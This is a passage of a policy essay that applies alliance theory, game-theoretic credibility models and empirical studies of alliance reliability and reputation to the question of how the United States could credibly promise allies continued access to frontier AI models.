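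How much each side worries also depends on how much it needs the other. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, which is needing an ally's help, from indirect dependence, which is wanting to keep the ally out of an enemy's hands. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on the United States, while the United States depended on Europe only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Snyder thought the dilemma was weaker with two superpowers than it had been before 1914.

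Frontier AI is similar because the main alternative to American models is Chinese models, which few allied defence ministries could adopt. Washington therefore has little reason to fear that its allies will switch sides. But allies can rely less on their indirect value than West Germany could, because suspending a ministry's access gives no territory to a rival.

### What the ally and the guarantor fear

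For the ally, abandonment includes partial failures as well as a complete cut-off. The guarantor or the developer could limit how much the ally can use the service, or provide a weaker version than American agencies get. These partial failures may be more likely than a cut-off, because they cause less of a diplomatic row and the ally may not detect them.

The ally's fear of entrapment is mostly about having rules imposed on it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in July 2026 that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". He wanted a say in the controls but did not object to them in principle. That is a reasonable request from a country that would have to enforce them.

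The European Union feared both abandonment and entrapment that month, because it wanted Mythos but would not bargain over its own laws. It had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope of a future dialogue on technology, which it expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Putting all three on one agenda makes a trade possible, but also makes it easier for Washington to ask for concessions on chips in return for models.

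The guarantor worries about leakage and reckless use. Leakage, like entrapment, becomes more likely as the relationship gets closer, with more users, more staff exchanges and earlier access. It is not entrapment in the strict sense, because an ally that loses a password has not drawn the guarantor into a conflict.

Reckless use fits Snyder's idea of entrapment better. For example, an allied cyber command could use an American model to break into a Chinese port's computers, and Beijing could trace the tool and retaliate against American companies. The ally might have taken the risk because it assumed Washington would support it. Officials would have to consider this kind of event before giving a foreign military a model with few safeguards.

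In Snyder's account, a state restrains a reckless ally, usually by threatening to withhold support. Hosted access makes that threat simple to carry out, because the developer can suspend one account and leave the others running. This power protects the guarantor against entrapment, but it also makes allies fear abandonment. Even a justified suspension for misuse reminds other allies that they could lose access too. An ally can protect itself against abandonment, for example by keeping a copy of the weights on its own machines, but the guarantor then loses its means of restraint.

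### How often entrapment happens

Guarantors may overestimate the risk of entrapment. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far alliance commitments had caused American military conflicts since 1948. He found only five possible cases of entrapment, in a period when the United States had more than 60 formal allies: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these cases, he found other important motives or signs that the United States had limited its support.

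Beckley studied entanglement, in which an alliance pulls a state into a conflict against its own interests for any reason, such as fear for its reputation. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the cause is the ally's aggressive behaviour.

Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, thinks Beckley's test was too easy to pass. Beckley's data included 188 disputes, but he looked closely only at the 18 that made up the five episodes. Lind argues that the other 170 might not have survived the same scrutiny. In the Korean War, which Beckley did not count, American officials argued that failing to fight would discredit the United States with its European allies. President Kennedy's advisers had similar fears about Berlin during the Cuban missile crisis.

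Lind also objects to Beckley's definition, which treats a government that fights to protect its reputation with allies as having trapped itself. She replies that this is one way alliances entangle states, since without the alliances they would have no such reputation to protect. She adds that a list of exceptions that includes Vietnam is not very comforting, whatever share of the total it makes up.

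Lind is persuasive about entanglement, but her examples show few allies deliberately or carelessly dragging the United States into war. A later research review, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), supports both points. It reports that entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, though it was never the only cause, and that scholars have not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by the American commitment.

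The evidence is less reassuring about crises short of war. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, then an American treaty ally. Washington had kept its commitment vague so that Taipei could not drag it into a conflict. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* treats the crisis as showing the limits of this approach. Rapp-Hooper uses the same crisis to argue that vagueness can make entrapment more likely, because once the shooting starts, the guarantor feels pressure to intervene to show that its vague promise was real.

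None of these studies measures the kind of entrapment allies fear from AI. If the Dutch stopped selling chipmaking machines to China because of American pressure, that decision would not appear in a list of military disputes. Such pressure is ordinary in alliances and probably far more common than being dragged into a war, but it counts as entrapment only if the ally would have chosen differently without it.

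Beckley argues that entrapment is rare because American leaders insert loopholes into agreements, shirk burdensome commitments and restrain their partners. He counts seven cases in which the United States broke a commitment, held an ally back from attacking someone else, or both. Some of these actions protected the United States from entrapment but would have looked like abandonment to the ally.

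A guarantor that hosts the model can suspend an ally's access even faster than it could use a treaty loophole, so its risk of entrapment is probably small as long as the weights stay at home. That weakens the case for keeping the promise vague. Washington could name reckless use as a ground for suspension, which would give an ally that behaved well a clearer idea of whether it could rely on the promise.

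## What makes a promise of access credible

If Washington named its grounds for suspending access, an ally would know what behaviour to avoid, but not whether Washington would keep its word in a crisis. An American president could sincerely promise Japan continued access to a frontier model and, two years later, have a strong reason to end it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. An ally that foresees such a change will doubt the promise from the start, even if it is sincere.

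*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or refrain from doing something in the future. It is credible if others believe the state will keep it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the modern study of credibility to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1954 the United States threatened to answer even minor attacks on its allies with general nuclear war, which was hard to believe because the Soviet Union would have retaliated against America itself. Schelling argued that a state could make such a threat more believable by leaving itself as little choice as possible about whether to carry it out.

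### When the guarantor would keep its word

Suppose an access arrangement is worth 2 units a year to the United States, because the ally buys American services and helps enforce export controls. Breaking the promise would bring a one-time extra gain of 10, perhaps by freeing up computing power, but the ally would then end the arrangement. If the United States values a gain at δ times the same gain a year earlier, the future gains it would lose are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ). It keeps its promise only if that sum is at least 10, which requires δ to be at least 5/6, or about 83%.

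In general, δ must be at least T/(T + g), where T is the one-off gain from breaking the promise and g is the yearly gain from keeping it. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Change to the example | One-off gain from breaking (T) | Yearly gain from keeping (g) | Weight needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| A crisis makes the computing power more valuable | 30 | 2 | 94% |
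| Breaking the promise brings a penalty of 4 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| The guarantor gets more from the ally | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| The guarantor comes to need the ally less | 10 | 0.5 | 95% |

A government can fall below the required weight without being very short-sighted. If it valued next year at 95% of this year, but saw a 15% chance that an election or a change in technology would end the arrangement anyway, the combined weight would be about 81%. The crisis row is the most worrying for allies because they want a guarantee mainly for crises, when the guarantor has most to gain from breaking it.

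The calculation probably overstates the guarantor's incentive to keep its promise, because it assumes that the ally ends the arrangement for good after a single breach. Real allies are more forgiving. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 while Washington was withholding two of Anthropic's models from Europe. If Washington expects an ally to keep cooperating after being cut off, it has less to lose by cutting the ally off.

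### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a state can make its stated intentions credible. It can sink costs, which means spending resources up front that it will not recover, as a government does when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to be worse off later if it fails to follow through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is a leader who makes a public commitment and would anger voters at home by abandoning it.

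If Washington paid for a computing centre for allied cyber defenders, it would be sinking a cost. The spending would show that the current government valued the arrangement, but the money would be gone whether or not a later government cut off access, so the spending alone would not change T or g. If the president promised Japan access in a speech to Congress, he would be tying his hands, at least a little. This would lower T because breaking the promise would then do him some political harm.

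Patell and Guest add two types of cost. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory, fall due later whatever the state does. Reducible costs are like a deposit, which the state pays at the start and recovers if it behaves as promised. A deposit makes a promise more credible to an ally than upkeep does, because the guarantor loses it only by breaking its word.

The same distinction helps explain why states write alliances down instead of just helping one another when it suits them. The political scientist James Morrow gave two reasons. A written alliance can signal that a state intends to help, provided that the signal requires some sacrifice, since any state can make a statement that requires none. It can also change the state's later choice by adding a penalty for not helping. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused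 these two functions before Fearon separated them. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 does little of either for access, because signing it required almost no sacrifice from Washington and it contains no promise of access to break.

Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs, even though it locks them in and increases the risk of war. Reiter thinks real leaders do the reverse, preferring to spend money in advance so they can still stay out of the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members argue they may stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty.

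Reiter limits this claim to promises to go to war, and he expects states to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility is less dangerous. Serving a Japanese water company for another month is far less risky than fighting a nuclear power, so a promise of access should be easier to make binding than a promise to fight. Washington would still resist any duty to leave a dangerous model running, so the binding part of the promise would probably have to be limited to ruling out cutoffs for other reasons, such as a trade dispute or a chip shortage.

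### How often allies have kept their promises in war

States have a long record of keeping or breaking written promises to their allies, but all of it concerns war. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that two studies from the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars in only 27% and 23% of cases. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and that some do not require members to fight at all. They compared what each state did with what its own treaty required, and found that states kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

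Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, took the same approach but updated the data and extended the period to 2003. They found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments 50% of the time overall, but only 41% of the time for defence pacts, the kind of alliance most like NATO. Most of the gap between the two studies seems to come from the added years, since states fulfilled their commitments less often after 1945.

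*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a separate attempt to update the data, puts the rate at about two-thirds over 200 years. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but attributes their low figure to a few closely related cases. With so few cases, classifying one war differently can noticeably change the result.

Judgments of whether the United States has kept its alliance promises depend heavily on how compliance is defined. Storm writes that data from Berkemeier and Fuhrmann imply that the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945. Reiter allows for the flexible language in the treaties and finds no clear violation by any state in the same period.

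Storm thinks the statistical studies understate how reliable alliances are. They include only alliances that faced a war between states, so they leave out any alliance that deterred every attacker. They also require a state to join the fighting, so they count an ally that sends weapons or ships but stays out of combat as having failed. The terms of treaties also make reliability hard to judge. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, both Pakistan and the United States belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but the United States had limited its promise there to communist aggression. It therefore had no duty to defend Pakistan under that treaty, although a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to do so.

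Storm's criticism is convincing, but some of these problems would be smaller for hosted access, because an ally can record interruptions without waiting for a war. Reiter's finding is still a reason to be cautious about a clean record, because a state that promises very little will rarely break its word.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted broken commitments. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate treaties, which she explains by the milder consequences they face. Research described by IGCC, a University of California conflict and cooperation institute, disputes the role of democracy and emphasises the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege. On either account, allies have some reason to be cautious about the United States. It is a major power, its procedure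 for releasing frontier models changed repeatedly in 2026, and hosted access gives it an easy opportunity to renege.

### When an ally should rely on the promise

Suppose an ally gains 10 units if it builds its cyber defences around an American model and keeps its access. If Washington cuts off access, the ally loses 20, because it has retired its old tools and its staff no longer know how to work without the model. Using its own weaker system would give it a certain gain of 1. If *p* is the chance that access holds, the expected value of relying on the promise is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This is better than the ally's own system only if *p* is above 70%.

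At a 60% chance, relying on the model would be worth −2, which is worse for the ally than having neither the model nor its own system. This makes alliances with doubtful partners hard to explain. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* asks why states form them, given that they mostly sign military alliances to fight better and deter attackers.

The 74.5% rate that Leeds, Long and Mitchell found would be just high enough for the ally in this example, while the rates in the newer studies would be too low. But a state might leave a hospital's software running even if it refused to send soldiers to a war, or restrict its software over a security flaw even if it would fight for the ally. The historical rates are therefore a poor estimate of *p*, and no good estimate exists.

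The guarantor can change the ally's decision without raising *p*. With a notice period that gave it time to switch to another model, the ally might lose 8 instead of 20 if access were cut off, and the *p* it needed would fall from 70% to 50%. Without the notice period, if the ally's own system gave it a gain of 4 instead of 1, it would need a *p* of 80% before relying on the American one.

### Statutes, licences and notice periods

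Congress could pass a law that barred the executive from cutting off named allies except on stated grounds. A president who broke the promise would then risk lawsuits and a fight with Congress. The law would also outlast the officials who made the promise, which would help with the changes in policymaking that Leeds found damaging. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington could share the benefits of advanced AI, suggests formal treaties when the stakes become very high. A treaty would be harder to obtain because two-thirds of the US Senate must approve it.

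Laws often fail because of how their terms are defined. Patell and Guest give the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. During the air strikes on Libya in 2011, the US government argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities and that the limit therefore did not apply. A law against "terminating" an ally's access might similarly fail to cover slowing the service or providing a weaker version of the model. Almost any such law would also contain an exception for national security, and the executive would usually decide when to use it.

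A better procedure might help more than a flat ban. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security risks of frontier models, with new legal powers for emergencies and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. He argues that the government lacked proportionate remedies when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

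Rasser also notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Some observers would call the June order retaliation, though his argument does not depend on that. That possibility is troubling for allies because they could lose access to a model over a dispute between Washington and a developer that did not involve them. An independent agency would make this less likely. But the president might still choose its leaders, and Rasser accepts that critics will expect industry or politicians to capture it.

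A standing licence would be quicker to arrange than a statute. The Commerce Department could approve vetted organisations in Norway, Japan and other named allies in advance, so that new restrictions on foreigners would not apply to them. It did something similar on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. To cut off a Norwegian power company, officials would have to revoke that company's permission and explain the decision to Oslo. An accidental cut-off would therefore be much less likely than a deliberate one.

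A licence is weak as a promise of access because the department that grants it can usually revoke it. Doing so would cause Washington some diplomatic trouble but little else. The licence would also have to cover successor models, so that a Norwegian company with permission to use Mythos 5 could move on to Mythos 5.1.

A notice period works mainly by reducing the ally's loss. It can also weaken the guarantor's temptation to cut off access, if that temptation is brief. A 30-day notice period would remove the reason for cutting off the ally if American agencies needed extra computing power for only two weeks, but it would only delay the breach if they needed it for a year.

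A notice period is hard to keep in an emergency. The officials who gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply in June would not have agreed to leave its models running for a month. A realistic clause would therefore allow an immediate suspension for a security flaw, but limit it to the affected model and end it after a fixed number of days unless officials gave reasons for renewing it. Without such limits, Washington could avoid the notice period by calling any cut-off an emergency.

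### Servers, weights and locked chips on allied soil

In ancient Greece, enemies sometimes exchanged hostages to secure a peace agreement, as Reiter recounts. Patell and Guest propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States would place a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so the United States would lose little as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, and an unusually practical one because the United States would not need the host to return the chips.

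Patell and Guest designed the idea for promises to adversaries, but allies already host American data centres. If the chips there were valuable enough, the threat of seizure would reduce what Washington gains by cutting off access. However, the chips belong to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so seizure would punish the companies directly and the US government only indirectly. It would also deter other investors. Washington would know that an allied government that relied on American troops would hesitate to seize American property over a suspended account.

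Placing a copy of the weights on the ally's own machines would be a much stronger guarantee, because Washington could no longer switch off that version of the model. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that removes an option instead of just discouraging it. However, thieves would have another place to steal the weights from, and Washington would lose its power to stop misuse. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes unmonitored access to the most powerful models as a way of sharing power, a much larger concession than sharing benefits. The guarantee would also weaken over time, because Washington could refuse to supply the next version.

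Hardware might reduce that trade-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that can enforce rules on the chip and prove to outsiders how someone has used it. In principle, a Norwegian data centre could run an American model on such chips until an agreed date, while the hardware stopped Norway from copying the weights and the United States from ending the service early. This would make the American promise credible by preventing the United States from breaking it, without adding a penalty for doing so.

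Norway would then have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two groups of countries that distrust each other could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. This protects against secret tampering by one side, but it doesn't help an ally worried about losing access, because either side might be able to cause a lock by making its own processor disagree. They also warn that if one bloc built the processor for the other's chips, hidden flaws in the licensing mechanism could let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

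Theft is a problem for the guarantor as well. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and that device would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled, so other safeguards would have to catch it. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so an ally that needs a firm promise in 2027 could not rely on it.

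### Joint decisions and mutual dependence

An agreement could require a joint board, on which each ally has a vote, to approve any suspension of access. Washington would then have to persuade others or openly override them, which is politically harder than sending a private letter to a company. *Sharing the AI Windfall* counts a seat with real decision-making power as power-sharing too, and American officials would probably agree.

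The voting rule would be hard to agree on. If every member had a veto, one government could keep its own compromised account open during an attack. If a majority could decide, the others might outvote the country that had developed the model. Washington would almost certainly demand the right to act alone in an emergency. Even if it did not get that right, an American developer would obey its orders whatever the board decided. An ally would have more control over a model it partly owned, but if an American company owned the model, a vote would give the ally grounds to object to a cutoff and little power to restore service.

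Mutual dependence gives the guarantor more reason to keep its promise. American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. If the Netherlands supplied its machines more reliably because Dutch agencies had good access to American models, Washington would gain more each year from keeping its promise. In the earlier example, raising that gain from 2 to 5 lowered the weight Washington had to give each following year from 83% to 67%. This requires no new institution, since the supply chains already exist.

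However, the ally also has a commitment problem. Withholding parts or maintenance would hurt ASML and its Dutch suppliers, so the United States might doubt that the Netherlands would do it over losing access to a model for a few weeks. Norway has no comparable product to withhold, so it would need others to retaliate on its behalf. The arrangement also weakens if the United States learns to make the same products at home.

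Allies could make retaliation more believable by agreeing on it beforehand. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If one participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so nobody had to assemble a majority to reimpose them.

An AI agreement could use the same method. For example, a Dutch commitment to enforce a particular export control could lapse if an American order kept Dutch cyber defenders off an agreed model for more than 30 days. Washington would know the consequence before it acted, and the Dutch government would not have to decide whether to impose it in the middle of a dispute. The danger is that a technical failure at a developer's data centre might be mistaken for a breach. The commitment that lapses would also have to be one that Washington wanted and the Dutch did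 not, because dropping a control that the Dutch supported anyway would mostly hurt them.

### What a leading AI state can promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. This is a harder case than promising access to allies. An adversary that was not convinced might start a war to stop the technology in time.

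In one model, a state is about to gain an advantage over a second state, which must decide whether to attack preemptively without knowing whether the first is restrained or aggressive. The first state can tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive government will keep the promise, and the second state has no reason to attack, even if it cannot tell what the first intends. Sunk costs do not make the promise credible, because an aggressive government would incur them too. It has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, since it can exploit its advantage later.

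Two problems make a large enough penalty difficult to arrange. The first state may become so much richer and stronger that a penalty that looks huge today seems trivial, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The second is the type shift problem, in which the government may change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes the aims of those already there. They conclude that a credible promise would be difficult if the adversary were certain that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. It would be more feasible if the adversary were uncertain, particularly if the United States combined several measures.

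A promise to give an ally access to AI should be easier to keep than a promise not to dominate a rival. Washington would gain far less by cutting off Norway's power companies from AI than by dominating a rival, so a modest penalty might be enough to deter it. The promise to an ally is also easier to check, because Norway mainly has to find out whether its service still works as well as it should, while an adversary would need to know that the United States had no dangerous AI system hidden anywhere. American voters might also care more about a broken promise to an ally than about one to an enemy.

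Partial reassurance is less likely to change an ally's decision than an adversary's. Washington may prevent a war by making a rival slightly more confident of its own safety, because war would be terrible for the rival too. The ally in the earlier calculation has a reasonable alternative, and it should keep using its own system until it is more than 70% confident in the promise of access. Vague reassurances that raise its confidence from 40% to 60% would not change its best decision.

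The power shift problem applies to allies too. As American AI improves, an ally has more to lose from a cut-off, while the United States may need that ally's help less. If Washington's yearly gain from the deal fell from 2 to 0.5, it would have to value each year at 95% of the year before to keep the same promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that other states might refuse any deal with Washington if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that AI could let it break its commitments with little or no penalty. This is speculative, but it gives allies good reason to secure terms while Washington still needs their machines, memory chips and markets.

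Patell and Guest observe that a promise may only have to last until the strategic situation changes. By the same reasoning, an ally could ask for a three-year guarantee that Washington renewed every year. Officials would find this easier to accept than a permanent duty, and each renewal would give the ally evidence about the current government instead of the one that first signed. If Washington declined to renew, the ally would still have two years of access in which to find an alternative, provided Washington honoured the remaining term.

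## Whether breaking a promise to one ally changes what others expect

Norway can judge an American promise of access by how Washington treats Norway, and also by how it treats Britain or Japan. If allies judge promises this way, breaking a promise to one damages the guarantor's relationships with others too. This gives the guarantor more reason to keep its promises, which makes all of them more believable.

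In the earlier example, Washington would gain 10 units once by breaking its promise to one ally and then lose 2 units a year, so it kept its word only if it valued each year at 83% or more of the year before. If two similar allies would also end their arrangements in response, the yearly loss would rise to 6 units and the threshold would fall to 63%. If the other allies would not react, the threshold would stay at 83%. Scholars have disagreed for decades about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

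### Four accounts of what allies learn

Thomas Schelling, whose work on credibility began the modern debate, argued that a country's commitments are interdependent. If the United States gives way in one place, others will expect it to give way in the next, because they cannot see what American officials intend and those officials' conduct elsewhere is some of the best evidence they have. American leaders have often reasoned this way. *What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) quotes President Lyndon Johnson's warning that after a defeat in Vietnam, "no nation can ever again have the same confidence" in American promises.

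Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing applied the same logic to alliances. They thought that a state could build a reputation for loyalty by supporting its allies repeatedly, and rely on that reputation later. Japan does not have to care about Norway for this to apply, as long as it believes that the same officials, laws and habits would decide its own case. That is quite plausible for hosted access, because one department in Washington can restrict a model for every ally at once.

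Jonathan Mercer disputed this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that observers attribute behaviour they dislike to a state's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. By this reasoning, if Washington kept Japan connected during a chip shortage, Tokyo would conclude that the Americans had chips to spare or needed Japanese help. If Washington cut Japan off, Tokyo would blame American character. A guarantor can therefore get a bad reputation among its allies but hardly ever a good one. Mercer added that even a bad reputation does not always lead allies to expect the same behaviour next time, and he concluded that no state should fight just to look loyal.

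In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a commitment by the power and interests behind it at the time. He studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used their opponents' record of backing down to predict what they would do next. A careful ministry in Norway might well reason the same way. To judge whether its access to frontier AI will last through a crisis, it needs to know how much computing power the United States will have and what the United States would lose by cutting Norway off. It would learn little about either from how Washington had treated Japan three years earlier. But Press studied opponents in crises, and an ally deciding whether to rely on a promise for its defence has more time to think and more past behaviour to examine.

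Henry thinks all three are wrong to assume that allies want a guarantor to be loyal to everyone. He argues that each ally wants the guarantor to be reliable, which he defines as agreeing with that ally about which interests matter most and how to pursue them. An unreliable guarantor may be too timid, which raises the risk of abandonment, or too aggressive, which raises the risk of entrapment. Two allies can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same event, and an ally that fears a war may be relieved when the guarantor refuses to support a reckless third state.

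His evidence is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, which concerned a few small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The islands were more than 100 miles from Taiwan but close to the Chinese mainland, so Communist forces could shell them easily. For seven months, American officials worried that pressing the Nationalists to leave would make the United States look disloyal. Most of its other allies were urging it to do so, because they feared a war with China more than a Nationalist retreat.

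This was a demanding test, since American leaders were unusually anxious about their prestige at the time. But the islands were never the main promise. Washington signed a defence treaty with the Nationalists during the crisis and stood by Taiwan itself, so the episode shows that allies can welcome disloyalty on a side issue, not that they would have welcomed the loss of Taiwan. Henry later extended the argument to five cases from 1949 to 1969 in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, and concluded that damage to other alliances is possible but not inevitable.

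The equivalent for AI would be the earlier case in which an allied cyber command uses an American model against a Chinese port. Japan might want Washington to suspend that ally at once, and would trust Washington less if it did nothing. A shortage of computing capacity would also divide allies. If American data centres could serve only one of two allies during an attack, each would hope Washington refused the other.

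### Working out how much one cut-off should matter

Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a guarantor is reliable, and that reliable guarantors cut off access in 10% of crises like the present one, while unreliable guarantors do so in 60%. Out of 100 guarantors like this one, 80 would be reliable and 8 of those would cut off access, while 20 would be unreliable and 12 of those would. Reliable guarantors therefore account for 8 of the 20 cut-offs, so if the observer sees the guarantor cut off an ally, their confidence that it is reliable should fall from 80% to 40%.

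Now suppose the crisis is so severe that 90% of reliable guarantors and 95% of unreliable ones would have cut access. Reliable guarantors would account for 72 of every 91 cut-offs, so the observer's belief that the guarantor is reliable would fall only from 80% to 79%. The observer sees the same act as in the first case but learns almost nothing from it, because nearly all guarantors of either kind would have cut access.

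In the table, the observer always starts at 80%. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the observer sees | Chance if the guarantor is reliable | Chance if it is unreliable | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off in an ordinary crisis | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| A cut-off that almost any state would order | 90% | 95% | 79% |
| Access continues through an ordinary crisis | 90% | 40% | 90% |
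| The guarantor suspends a reckless third ally | 60% | 20% | 92% |

Scholars disagree largely about which row of the table describes real events. Schelling's argument fits the top row, in which an act distinguishes well between the two kinds of guarantor. Press would expect an observer who understood the guarantor's interests to find most cut-offs unsurprising, as in the second row. Mercer accepts that allies may react badly to a cut-off, but he would reject the third row, because observers who attribute good behaviour to circumstances will keep their estimate at 80%. Henry's argument leads to the bottom row, where the observer defines reliability by its own interests and is reassured by disloyalty to someone else.

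Schelling's and Mercer's views have different implications for how trust can be regained. If an observer's trust has fallen to 40% and the observer gives proper credit for good behaviour, access has to last through three ordinary crises before trust is back above 80%. If Mercer is right, good behaviour may never restore it.

The calculation also assumes that a guarantor is equally reliable to everyone. Japan might think there is only a 50% chance that Washington's reliability towards Norway is connected to its reliability towards Japan. A cut-off in Norway would then lower Japan's belief to 60%, halfway between 80% and 40%. In the previous section's example, an ally needed to be more than 70% sure of its access before relying on an American model. With these figures, Japan would stop relying on the model if it saw more than a 25% chance of a connection. Scholars can therefore agree that breaking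 a promise to one ally only partly changes what others expect, and still disagree about whether the change is large enough to affect a decision.

### How states treat allies that have broken their word

The most direct evidence comes from states choosing new allies. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) found that after leaders had an opportunity to honour an alliance commitment, their reputation for keeping or breaking such commitments affected both the formation of later alliances and involvement in disputes. His models cover pairs of states during a leader's time in office, so a new leader starts with a new record.

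Focusing on occasions that tested a commitment improved on earlier work, because a state that nobody asked for help has not shown whether it is reliable. But Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that Gibler had not considered how power and democracy might change the effect. Their study of 60 states suggests that other states forgive violators under some conditions. The case of a very powerful violator matters most for frontier AI, because an ally that loses access to an American model has few alternatives.

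Mark Crescenzi and colleagues reached a similar result to Gibler's in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), using treaty data from 1816 to 2000. They measured each state's alliance history as a potential partner would see it, on the theory that governments weigh reputation alongside their immediate concerns. States with a better record of honouring alliances were more likely to gain new ones. The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, summarising this research in War on the Rocks, added that such states get better terms.

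A state that has broken its promises may form fewer alliances because others avoid it or because it has lost interest in alliances itself. This is a problem for all of these studies, because the number of treaties a state signs does not show which reason applies.

LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, come closest to testing the calculation above. They reasoned that a violation is weaker evidence of a state's unreliability in "harder times", when many states are breaking their commitments at once, so they gave each state an unreliability score that puts more weight on violations in easier times. Mali and Malta had each broken one commitment, but Mali scored 6 for its violation in 1960, while Malta scored 81 for its violation in 1987.

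LeVeck and Narang then tested whether the score predicted a state's chance of gaining an alliance in a given year, using 4,794 yearly observations of individual states. According to the online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters*, a higher score went with a lower chance in all three main versions of the test, each time at the 1% significance level. A simple count of violations was a much weaker predictor, significant only at the 10% level in one version and not at all in the other two. Other states evidently paid attention to the circumstances in which a government had defaulted.

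The size of the effect is harder to state because the appendix rounds the main coefficient to −0.01. If the coefficient were exactly −0.01, Malta's odds of gaining an alliance in a given year would be about half of Mali's, assuming the two were otherwise alike. LeVeck and Narang also controlled for outside threats to a state's security, which reduced the data to 2,217 observations. The score was then no longer statistically significant in one of three versions.

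A state's chance of gaining a new alliance dropped right after it violated an alliance and recovered over about 15 years. A great power looking for treaty partners can tolerate that wait, but an ally that took 15 years to trust the United States again would have missed many generations of AI models.

None of these studies measures what existing allies expect. They record new treaties, but a worried ally seldom leaves an old one. It can stay in NATO, say nothing in public and spend money on an alternative. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* similarly found that states still sign treaties with unreliable partners, but protect themselves by signing more treaties with others. If allies respond the same way to losing access to a model, their budgets will show the damage long before their treaties do.

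### How adversaries treat states that have backed down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made the main statistical case against Press and Mercer in 2015, using records of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They tested whether a state that had recently backed down without using force was more likely to face a new challenge. They gave a state's bad reputation full weight the year after it backed down and reduced that weight to zero over ten years. They counted only disputes that the other side had started, because a leader who has just backed down may start one to restore the state's reputation.

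A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not done so for ten years. This estimate controls for each state's number of past disputes, power, alliances, form of government and distance from the challenger. Without the control for past disputes, it was more than two and a half times as likely, so part of the raw effect came from some states being involved in more disputes.

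A concession had less effect on states that had only watched it. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country that had won the concession, the increase in the chance of a challenge fell from more than 100% to about 60%. This is the best available evidence that third parties respond to a state's reputation, though it concerns potential attackers rather than allies.

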